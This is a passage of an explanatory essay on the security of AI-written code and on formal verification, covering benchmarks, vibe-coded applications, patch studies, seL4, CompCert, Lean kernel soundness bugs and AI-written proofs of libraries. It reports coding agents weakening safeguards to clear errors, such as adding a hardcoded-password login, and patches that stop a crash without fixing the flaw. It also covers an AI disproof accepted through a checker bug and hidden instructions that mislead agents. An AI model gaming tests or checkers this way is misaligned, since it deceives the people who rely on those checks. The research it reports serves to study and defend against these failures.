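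On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62 per cent, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73 per cent. This was the first meaningful gain since the tests began, but its size is uncertain. Veracode tested 18 models in the autumn and 11 in the summer, so part of the rise may come from adding stronger models. The scores for the four flaw types average only 50.4 per cent, which doesn't match the overall 62, and a three-point gain in one type adds less than a point to the overall average. Vonk suggests that the mismatch might come from unequal numbers of tasks, which would be possible only if Veracode had changed its spring design, where every flaw type had the same number. The July results have a similar mismatch, with an overall average of 56 per cent but averages of 51 for models specialised for coding and 52 for general-purpose ones. The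 breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the overall averages.

The record is also less impressive than it looks, because it is only one point above the 72 per cent that Veracode (2025) gave GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn, a difference of less than one task out of 80. Comparing successive models from one company gives better evidence of progress. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62 per cent in the summer, so Opus 5.5 passed about nine more of the 80 tasks.

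These figures do not measure how likely a finished program is to be safe. They may understate the security of web code, because the scanner checks one function and the rest of the program may clean up the text. More importantly, they overstate security because no task tests access control, the rules about who may see or change what. A model could score 100 per cent and still write a login page that ignores passwords.

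### Applications built by prompting

Deng and colleagues looked at whole applications instead. They studied vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want and leave nearly all the code to an AI. From public projects with traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, they selected 9,041 in which AI had made at least 90 per cent of the changes and written at least 90 per cent of the lines. Almost all were web applications, and 984 of those were running on the public internet. The researchers audited 200 of the 984, chosen at random.

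The researchers examined each application with four combinations of AI tools and security instructions, and found 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities after merging duplicates. An AI checker then tried harmless attacks on the live sites. Two researchers reviewed the vulnerabilities that passed this check and kept only those they both judged exploitable. That left 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications (91 per cent). The researchers rated about two-thirds of these vulnerabilities as high or critical severity, and the median flawed application had six.

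Broken access control was the most common problem, affecting 64 per cent of the applications. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large volume of customer information this way. Veracode leaves out this kind of flaw, so the two results together show worse security than either does alone.

The 91 per cent figure describes software built quickly. The median project took about eight days from first change to last, which leaves little time for review, and many people who use these tools have no training in security. Professional teams, by contrast, review their agents' work, as Cockroach Labs did. The study also has no comparison group of similar applications that people wrote by hand just as quickly, so it can't show how much of the insecurity comes from the AI.

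### Patches that stop the crash

Repairing a flaw is a different task from avoiding one. A patch must block every way of exploiting the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. The person or agent writing the patch usually starts from a proof of concept, which is a sample input that triggers the flaw. They can easily mistake blocking that input for fixing the flaw.

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by the security company 1Password (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious vulnerabilities in widely used programs, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The vulnerabilities became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the answers in training, and each needed changes in several places. In separate setups, the models made a single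 attempt, made repeated attempts with a checking tool, or explored freely. The study used nine kinds of prompt, some of which gave a wrong diagnosis. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known path to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did.

The models produced 6,480 patches, of which the team excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the outcomes for the rest:

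- 26.0 per cent were clean fixes.
- 20.1 per cent closed the hole but altered other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input.
- 53.9 per cent left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

The share of clean fixes rose to only 31 per cent with correct guidance about the flaw and its repair, and fell to 15 per cent with wrong guidance. The researchers had expected more than 67 per cent. Over a third of the patches that closed the hole were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, for example, users' text could reach a component that executes expressions. The sound repair replaces that component with a restricted one. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the text instead, which stops the known attack but leaves the dangerous component open to others.

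These rates apply to hard cases, because the researchers chose flaws with complicated repairs. The two models also did most of the grading, each marking its own patches and the other's, and people reviewed disagreements. Critics told 1Password that its default settings and cost limits may have held the agents back. Anthropic advised running each patched program against attacks rather than just reading the patch, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers. Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, so at one clean fix in four, a clean fix takes about $10 of computing, though working out which of the four is clean costs far more.

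Many benchmarks skip that work. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports an October study in which researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time, which is the score it would get from a benchmark that checks only for the crash. Only about 61 per cent of its patches passed the tests that the projects' maintainers had written for the real fix. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, explain that such tests are stricter because developers write them with the cause of the flaw and the intended repair in mind, so the tests check for both.

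The maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed one crash by correcting the faulty logic. An AI-style patch instead raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to accept. Both versions passed PHP's existing tests. Strict grading can also reject correct fixes. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix with its own test, but the test clashed with the maintainers' file, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

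*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap with a harder set of 213 repairs. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions that were running when the program crashed, so an agent could not simply add a check where the crash appeared. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97 per cent of cases. The rate fell to between 75 and 82 per cent when the researchers tried further inputs that exploit the same flaw, and to about half when they also checked that the program still handled ordinary inputs correctly.

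An earlier example from the same study involves mruby, a version of the Ruby language for small devices. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes failed to do so, and the program later read memory it should not have accessed. The developers corrected the constant, while the agent added a check where the program crashed, in one of several routines that read arguments. Similar calls through the other routines still read the wrong memory, and some calls that no longer crashed now gave wrong results without warning.

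### Why the flaws keep appearing

Models learn to program from public code, much of which is old and insecure. AI companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders cannot directly measure how this affects the code that models write, but Shen and colleagues offer indirect evidence. On an older benchmark of public vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled those published by human developers. Models that reproduce published patches can presumably also reproduce insecure code from their training data.

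Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5 per cent of the flaws in the audited applications to security requirements that the user never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server instead of in the visitor's browser. A program that omits these requirements looks the same as one that meets them. Nine flaws came from users who asked for something unsafe. One user told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, and the agent did so.

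Training may add to the problem. Developers commonly reward coding models for code that passes automatic tests, and most such tests check that a feature works rather than that an intruder can't misuse it. This would explain the patches that silence a crash. It also fits 100 of the flaws in the applications, which arose when an agent made an error message go away by weakening a safeguard. In one, the agent could not get the login service to work, so it added a second login with a fixed password in the code. Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the flaws, because when Deng and colleagues repeated some of the original tasks with newer models, the agent's notes mentioned the risk in about a fifth of the runs that produced the flaw. Passing tests is also a poor guide to quality more generally, as the maintainers' rejections in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*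 (2026) showed.

Deliberate tampering is the cause with the least evidence in these studies, none of which set out to find it. An attacker could plant insecure examples where a model will train on them, or hide instructions in a file that a coding agent will read. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* reports that such attacks on coding assistants often succeed, and that many defences stop fewer than half of the sophisticated ones. A sample of tests gives some idea of how many accidental flaws there are, but average pass rates are no protection against planted flaws, because an attacker can put them where the tests don't reach.

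### What makes ordinary code safer

The same studies contain good evidence that ordinary methods improve security. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions. GPT-5.6-Terra, a medium-strength model, reintroduced the flaw in 25.7 per cent of runs when given a short prompt.

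| Change from the standard set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Asking for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Adding a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

Moving from the weak model to the medium one helped a lot, but moving to the strongest did not. Adding a few words about production to the prompt cut the rate at which the original flaw returned by more than half, which suggests that the models can often write the safe version but don't do so by default. Veracode's prompts don't include such words, so its pass rates are probably lower than a careful user would get. The detailed prompt made the results worse. The researchers think that the agents followed its instructions literally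 and used less of their own judgment. They counted only the original flaw, so a run without it might have contained others.

Asking an agent to check its own work achieved little, but separate AI reviewers did well. On Juice Shop, a practice application with many known flaws, the AI auditors in the study found 95.7 per cent of them. When two security researchers independently examined 20 of the real applications, they found nothing that the auditors had missed. The auditors also raised many false alarms, and the team eventually discarded about 44 per cent of the suspected flaws. Justin Cappos, who helped to develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, says in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that such tools did better than expected, but he also calls many AI-written bug reports "a lot of junk". Hidden instructions can mislead an AI reviewer,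 just as they can mislead the agent that wrote the code.

Human programmers often write insecure code too. Veracode finds that 82 per cent of organisations carry security debt, meaning known flaws they have not fixed, and most of that code predates coding agents. Shen and colleagues planned to use human repairs as model answers, but had to discard some that did not remove the cause of the flaw. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) directly compared AI and human changes for more than 20,000 reported issues and found that the AI introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities, though the model was Llama 3.3, now several generations old. Neither Veracode's pass rate nor the 91 per cent has a matching figure for people, so nobody knows whether today's best agents write safer code than an average programmer does.

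That comparison may be enough for a buyer choosing between an agent and a contractor. Drexler's premise sets a harder standard, because it requires code that people can trust against a capable attacker, who needs only one flaw. Suppose an application has six vulnerabilities, a reviewer has a 95.7 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, and developers correctly repair every one caught. The chance that none remains is 0.957⁶, or about 77 per cent. With 60 vulnerabilities, it falls to 0.957⁶⁰, or about 7 per cent. Better reviewers would raise both probabilities, but large systems would still need an almost perfect reviewer or a proof that rules out the whole class of flaw.

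## How a program can be proved correct

In formal verification, a proof can cover every input because it treats a program's variables as unknowns, as algebra does. One line of algebra proves that (*n* + 1)² = *n*² + 2*n* + 1 for every number *n*, which nobody could establish by trying numbers one at a time.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A precondition is a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is a statement that must be true when the code finishes. The usual notation, which goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare in 1969, is {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true once C has finished. For a withdrawal from a bank account, the claim might be:

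{balance ≥ amount} balance := balance − amount {balance ≥ 0}

The sign := means that the variable on the left takes the value on the right. The proof works backwards from the postcondition. Replacing balance there with its new value, balance − amount, gives balance − amount ≥ 0, which is the precondition rearranged. The claim therefore holds for every balance and every amount. It doesn't cover the case where the customer asks for more than the account holds, so another part of the program has to prevent that. It also doesn't guarantee that the code will finish, which takes a separate argument.

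Longer programs need a chain of such claims, in which the postcondition of each step is the precondition of the next. Loops are harder, because the number of repetitions depends on the input. The solution is an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. The invariant is therefore true when the loop ends, however many times it ran.

### A bug that survived a proof

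Binary search finds a number in a sorted list, such as a patient's number in a hospital register. The program stores two positions, low and high, that mark the part of the list that could still contain the number, and checks the entry halfway between them. If that entry is too small, low moves to just after it, and if it is too large, high moves to just before it. Searching a list of a billion entries takes at most 30 checks.

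The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postcondition is that the program either returns a position holding the number or correctly reports that the number is absent. A suitable invariant is "if the number is in the list, it lies between low and high". This is true at the start because low and high mark the two ends of the list. Each pass keeps it true because in a sorted list, everything before an entry that is too small is also too small. If low passes high, no positions remain, so the number is absent. The gap between low and high shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end.

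In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley gave a proof that a binary search program was correct, and then tested the program. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program contained a bug. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

The faulty line computes the midpoint as (low + high)/2. An ordinary whole number in Java occupies 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1.5 billion, their sum should be 3 billion, but it wraps around to 3,000,000,000 − 2³², which is −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648, and no list has an entry at a negative position. Java stops with an error, while a C program may behave unpredictably. Tests on small lists pass because the fault appears only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which hardly anyone had in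 the 1980s.

Bentley's proof assumed that the line computes the average of two numbers, which is true of mathematical integers but not of a computer's integers. A modern verification tool that models 32-bit numbers requires a proof that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647. The available facts are that 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2,147,483,646. These allow a sum of up to 4,294,967,292, so the statement is false and cannot be proved.

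Changing the line to low + (high − low)/2 prevents the overflow that blocked the proof. The difference high − low is never larger than high, so it fits, and the result always lies between low and high. A programmer could instead add a precondition that the list has at most a billion entries. The proof would then work, but everyone who uses the program would have to check the list's length. In 2008, Bloch had to correct his first suggested fix for C because it relied on an overflowing addition, whose result the C standard leaves undefined.

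Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. The example shows this at least for handwritten proofs about idealised numbers. A tool with an accurate model of the machine would have caught the bug, but one built on Bentley's assumption would have accepted the program.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Tools for formal verification fall into two families. Those in the first, such as Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs), rely on automatic solvers. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants next to the code. The tool turns them into logical formulas, and a solver looks for values that would make one of them false, such as low and high both equal to 1.5 billion. If the solver proves that none exist, the program is verified. Sometimes the solver runs out of time, and the programmer has to supply a hint or a better invariant.

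In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, a person or an AI builds a proof in steps, and software fills in the routine ones. This method can handle statements that are too deep for a solver. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, tells Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that Lean is a large program, but users need to trust only its kernel, the part that checks proofs. They can also export a finished proof and run it through a different checker.

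Users of solver-based tools generally have no such proof to export, so they have to trust a large, complicated solver. Drexler's claim that a small program can check the AI's work therefore fits proof assistants better.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 50 plausible moves at each step. That gives 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, possible sequences, far too many to try. Someone who already has the right sequence needs to check only 20 steps, each against a fixed rule. Experience and good guesses narrow the search enormously without making the check any harder.

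The difference is just as large in practice. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains 2.5 million lines that people have built up over years. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a new checker can go through all of it in about 100 seconds. Checking the largest AI-written proofs is no longer trivial, though. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) describes a mathematician's attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a personal machine, which quickly ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

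### What people proved by hand

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the size of the job:

| | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
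| Code that the proof covered | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, about 3,500 printed pages |
| Work, including design and programming | about 25 person-years |
| Bugs found by testing and early use | 16 |
| Bugs found during the proof of the C code | 144 |

The proof rules out crashes, endless loops and whole classes of attack, such as overrunning a block of memory, as long as its assumptions hold. In 2009 those assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware. Most of the bugs the proof exposed were simple, such as typing mistakes and missing checks, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

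Much of the proof effort went into finding invariants, and the team proved more than 150 of them. Because the invariants depend on one another, a small change to the code could require a lot of new proof work. One new feature added less than five per cent to the code but took about a person-year to verify. By 2015 the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into the instructions a processor runs. A compiler can introduce errors into a correct program, so a proof about C code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler is faulty. CompCert translates in many small stages, and its developers proved in Rocq that each stage preserves the program's meaning. The original version took about three person-years.

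CompCert's record under testing is some of the best evidence that proofs work. By 2011 Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on random C programs, had exposed more than 300 bugs in C compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM. In CompCert it found six wrong translations of one kind, all due to a part the proof did not cover. The developers then extended the proof. After about six processor-years of testing in all, Csmith had found no wrong translations in the new version.

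Even so, industry adopted CompCert slowly. Its first public release was in March 2008, but according to CompCert's project site, no maker of critical flight software could count the use of a compiler towards certification until March 2026. That flight software runs a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

The labour required explains most of this. The seL4 team estimated that a second kernel would take under ten person-years, including the proof. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would need about 13,000 person-years, and probably more, because longer programs have more parts whose invariants interact. Few people had the skills, and they repeatedly had to revise finished proofs when the code changed. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from a company that specialises in the method, describes verified systems as "rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one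 another". The isolation adds work, since a team that uses Rocq cannot easily build on a proof from Isabelle.

### Why Drexler expects AI to change this

Drexler compares writing verified code to playing Go. AI systems mastered Go through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many moves and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward. The reward in Go is winning the game, and in verification it is the checker's acceptance of the proof. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* calls this acceptance a "hard-edged criterion for success". Tests are a softer criterion, as shown by the patches that stopped a crash without fixing the flaw.

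Verification is in one way easier than Go, because an AI writing a proof can backtrack any number of times, while a Go player cannot take back a bad move. Each accepted proof also becomes training data, so the next model should search better. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, worked much like this. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* describes Lean as the scaffolding for a "game" that the AI could play.

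If the reward is only yes or no and every attempt fails, the model learns nothing about which attempt came closest. The usual remedy is to split a large theorem into smaller ones, each with its own yes-or-no reward. In a proof like seL4's, that largely means guessing the right invariants. AI can guess thousands of invariants and use the checker to reject the bad ones.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, so no AI will be able to prove or refute every claim about every program. Drexler avoids most of this difficulty by having AI write the code and the proof together rather than prove things about existing code. If the AI gets stuck, it can rewrite the program to make it easier to prove correct. The seL4 team did the same by hand when it avoided awkward features of C.

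Failed proof attempts are harmless only if the checker rejects them. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts one false statement can be led to accept every other. If an AI found such a flaw during training, it would be rewarded for using it, much as the Berkeley team's agent got a better speed score by not storing the data.

### What still has to be right

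The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof about a program to hold in practice. It includes the checker, the compiler, the model of the processor, the physical hardware, and any tool that translates the program into the language of the proof. If nobody needs to trust the AI, as Drexler claims, people must trust these parts instead.

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) made the same claim in May about their system, which translates cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and uses AI to write the proofs. They wrote that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. Soundness means that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

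#### The bug in Lean's kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction.

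de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. For certain nested definitions, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition of its own. Parameters that the definition never used dropped out at this stage, before the kernel had checked them, so an invalid expression could hide there. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Nanoda did check that spot, but an older version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept an expression the disproof hid there. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had read the report about nanoda.

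An honest mistake would have been very unlikely to get through, because Lean's ordinary front end rejects the invalid expression. Someone has to bypass the front end and send the definition straight to the kernel. An AI under pressure to produce an accepted proof might do that. A security notice on Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Some people suggested blocking the bypass, but de Moura replied that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, and that the kernel must reject bad definitions by itself.

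The standard protection against errors that a proof assistant's kernel misses is to run several independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that this helps. He knows of no case in which a separate checker has caught such an error, and compares the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. He would rather have a simpler kernel. In Isabelle's design, the programming language ensures that only a few basic rules can create a theorem, so the system does not have to store enormous proofs for someone else to check. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

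But two days after he wrote, the Lean team reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. So a second checker helps, but less than a simple calculation suggests. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in a thousand, independently, both will miss only one in a million. That holds for accidental errors, but an attacker who knows of one bug in each checker can write a single proof that exploits both, as the Collatz disproof did.

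A stronger reply is to prove the checker itself correct. Work on such a proof in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) had already exposed one soundness bug. Carneiro's checker still contained the July bug, in a part the proof had not yet covered. In October, Lean began to ship with four extra checkers, and one command runs them all.

| Checker | Written in | Proof that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None |
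| nanoda | Rust | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| con-leche | Lean | Complete |
| con-ron | Rust | Complete, by comparison with con-leche |

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof. De Moura says that Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, supervised the work heavily. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, as long as the set theory the proof relies on is consistent too. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning is also slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Con-leche could be wrong despite the proof only if the proof depended on an undiscovered bug in that kernel.

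Con-leche is written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler could make it malfunction even though its design is correct. Con-ron does the same job but is written in Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

Users can also be misled without any fault in the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in Lean's code for cutting up text. The bug made a few lines of nonsense appear on screen with the blue marks of a checked proof. Ilunga's team found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

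These failures weaken but do not refute the claim that nobody needs to trust the AI. An attacker who could once look for a flaw anywhere in millions of lines of code must now find one in a few small programs that experts and AI systems are searching intensively. A bug in one of these programs is more serious because it casts doubt on every proof, but it is also easier to recover from, because once the developers have fixed the checker, they can rerun all the old proofs and the valid ones will pass.

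#### Compilers and models

The seL4 team originally assumed that its compiler worked correctly. A verified compiler such as CompCert makes that assumption unnecessary. The other solution is to verify the compiler's output, and the seL4 proof now extends to the machine instructions.

Either way, the proof depends on a model of what each instruction does. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor once contained the same kind of mistake as Bentley's, at a lower level. It omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler produced instructions that do not exist. Another program in the chain happened to reject them.

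The proof's description of the program can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that if an AI reads a program and writes its own model of it, the model may omit an error case, for example, and the proof will not reveal the omission. They prefer a translator with fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every model built with it. A check that takes less effort is to run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results.

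#### Hardware

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The seL4 proof guarantees that the kernel will never let an attacker's program write to the kernel's memory, but the program could use Rowhammer to change that memory without writing to it. Engineers can prove that a chip's design carries out its instructions correctly, but such proofs normally assume that a memory cell keeps its value. Drexler acknowledges in a footnote to *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* that proofs at this level require physics as well as logic.

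Timing leaks are different because they can occur even when the hardware works as its makers intended. A program that compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch takes slightly longer when more letters are right. A password of eight lower-case letters has 26⁸ possibilities, about 209 billion, but an attacker who can measure the time precisely can find the letters one by one in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. A proof that the program gives the right answer is still valid, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes. Programmers can write code whose running time does not depend on the secret, and can prove this too, but only if the processor's timing is predictable. Drexler says the seL4 kernel keeps one program's data secret from another provided that the processor allows no timing attacks.

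Finally, the factory has to make the chip as designed. Drexler concedes that present supply chains give attackers a real opportunity to tamper with chips, and that ordinary monitoring of factories gives only partial assurance. His long-term solution is manufacturing that places every atom precisely, so that one site could make and check a whole chip, but he describes this as not yet credible. A hospital worried about criminals on the internet can probably accept the remaining risk, since few of them could tamper with a chip factory, but a government that buys its chips from a rival has more reason to worry.

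## What AI systems have proved about real software

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification start-up, tried AI proof-writing on software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs call. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, roughly 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

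### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All the libraries already had fuzz tests, because they belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each test contains a short program, the entry point, that passes an input to some part of the library. The study covered 239 entry points. Turning one into a theorem takes five steps:

1. Take the existing test, which passes on a given input if the program exits normally.
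2. Compile the test and the library together into a single program of RISC-V instructions. RISC-V is an open and fairly simple instruction set for processors.
3. Put that program into a mathematical model of what each instruction does and how Linux responds to the program's requests.
4. State the theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program in the model exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code and expect always to be true.)
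5. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, and have Rocq's kernel check it.

The theorem covers every possible input. A fuzzer runs the program on one input at a time and could never try them all, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

A crash is a fault in any library, so nobody had to decide what each one was for. The theorem is therefore one of the specifications that Drexler expects to need almost no human work. Claude still had to find the invariants. For a library that reads text one character at a time, an invariant might be that the reading position never passes the end of the text.

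### Why the proofs concern compiled code

A proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on the compiler and needs no mathematical model of C, whose standard leaves the results of many operations undefined. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out that the method also works on existing programs unchanged, so developers don't have to rewrite them in a language designed for verification. Drexler had expected AI to write the code and the proof together, but Claude mostly worked with code that people had written without a proof in mind.

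A proof about the RISC-V version of a library does not cover the versions that most phones, desktop computers and servers run, because most phones have ARM processors and most desktops and servers have x86 ones. Most mistakes in the source code would, however, show up in all versions. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, but in late October Zellic and V12 announced what they believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library it relies on. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the work as a combination of leading AI models and expert human guidance.

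### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

Suppose a library copies a name from a file into a 256-byte buffer, and a two-byte number in the file gives the name's length. To prove that the copy is safe, Claude has to show that the length is at most 256. A two-byte number can be as large as 65,535, so Claude can't complete the proof.

If an earlier line of the program already limits the length, Claude needs a stronger invariant that includes this limit. If no line does, a file that specifies a 257-byte name will overrun the space. Claude can construct such a file, run the program on it and see whether it fails. Once the bug is patched, Claude can continue the proof.

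OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow, like the one in the example, in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. When the researchers planted seven bugs, random testing missed five of them. Random testing can easily miss bugs that appear only under rare conditions. If a program fails only when a four-byte number in the file has one particular value, a purely random input will trigger the failure about once in 4.3 billion tries. Real fuzzers improve the odds by favouring inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss the bug. A proof that the program never crashes on a given set of inputs can't miss it, because the theorem is false if any of those inputs causes a crash.

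Attempted proofs can also reveal design mistakes before anyone writes the code. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes an attempt to prove that accounts on a blockchain could always pay their fees. Within a few weeks, the attempt showed that the planned check was wrong because it covered only the sender's balance.

Finding bugs by formalising software takes much less effort than proving a whole program correct. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of Anthropic's software toolkits in Lean. Given a couple of short prompts, Opus 5.5 proposed 16 changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct.

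### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems do not guarantee that the libraries give the right answers. A library that read every number in a file as zero could satisfy them, as long as it exited normally.

They also apply only within the model, where each program runs as a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory and contains all its library code from the start. Many real programs use several threads and load shared libraries while running. OpenNET lists both, along with faulty hardware, among the risks that the study did not formalise.

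Each theorem covers one entry point, and there are only about two theorems per library. If a hospital's program calls a function that the fuzz test never reaches, the theorem does not cover that function. Claude failed to prove some targets. It proved others only after patching them, and those proofs do not apply to a hospital still running the unpatched version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

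Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Keles is optimistic about the method but is not much more confident in a system after hearing that it was verified. Here, "verified" means that calls through certain entry points cannot crash the library under stated conditions. That is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but it would not prevent a login page from accepting wrong passwords.

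### Why the proofs are so long

Proving 391 lines of C in cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, took about 630,000 lines of proof, or some 1,600 per line of code. The seL4 team proved a much stronger theorem with about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Much of the difference comes from proving things about compiled code. OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions typically has about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, and the compiled program also contains parts of the standard C library that the count of 391 leaves out. The seL4 team had a strong reason to keep its proofs short because people had to write and maintain them. An AI can write out ten similar cases separately, so it has less reason to look for one argument that covers them all.

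Nobody has to read such proofs, but longer ones take more computing to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too much for a personal machine to check, and the proofs in the library study are almost 14 times as long in total. However, they concern separate programs, so a user can check the proof for cJSON without checking the others.

### Proving what a program does

AI has also proved theorems about what programs do. In the same study, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for its file format. Claude also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus that it matches a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the usual Python interpreter.

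The proof could not show that this description was accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all exceptions the team already knew about.

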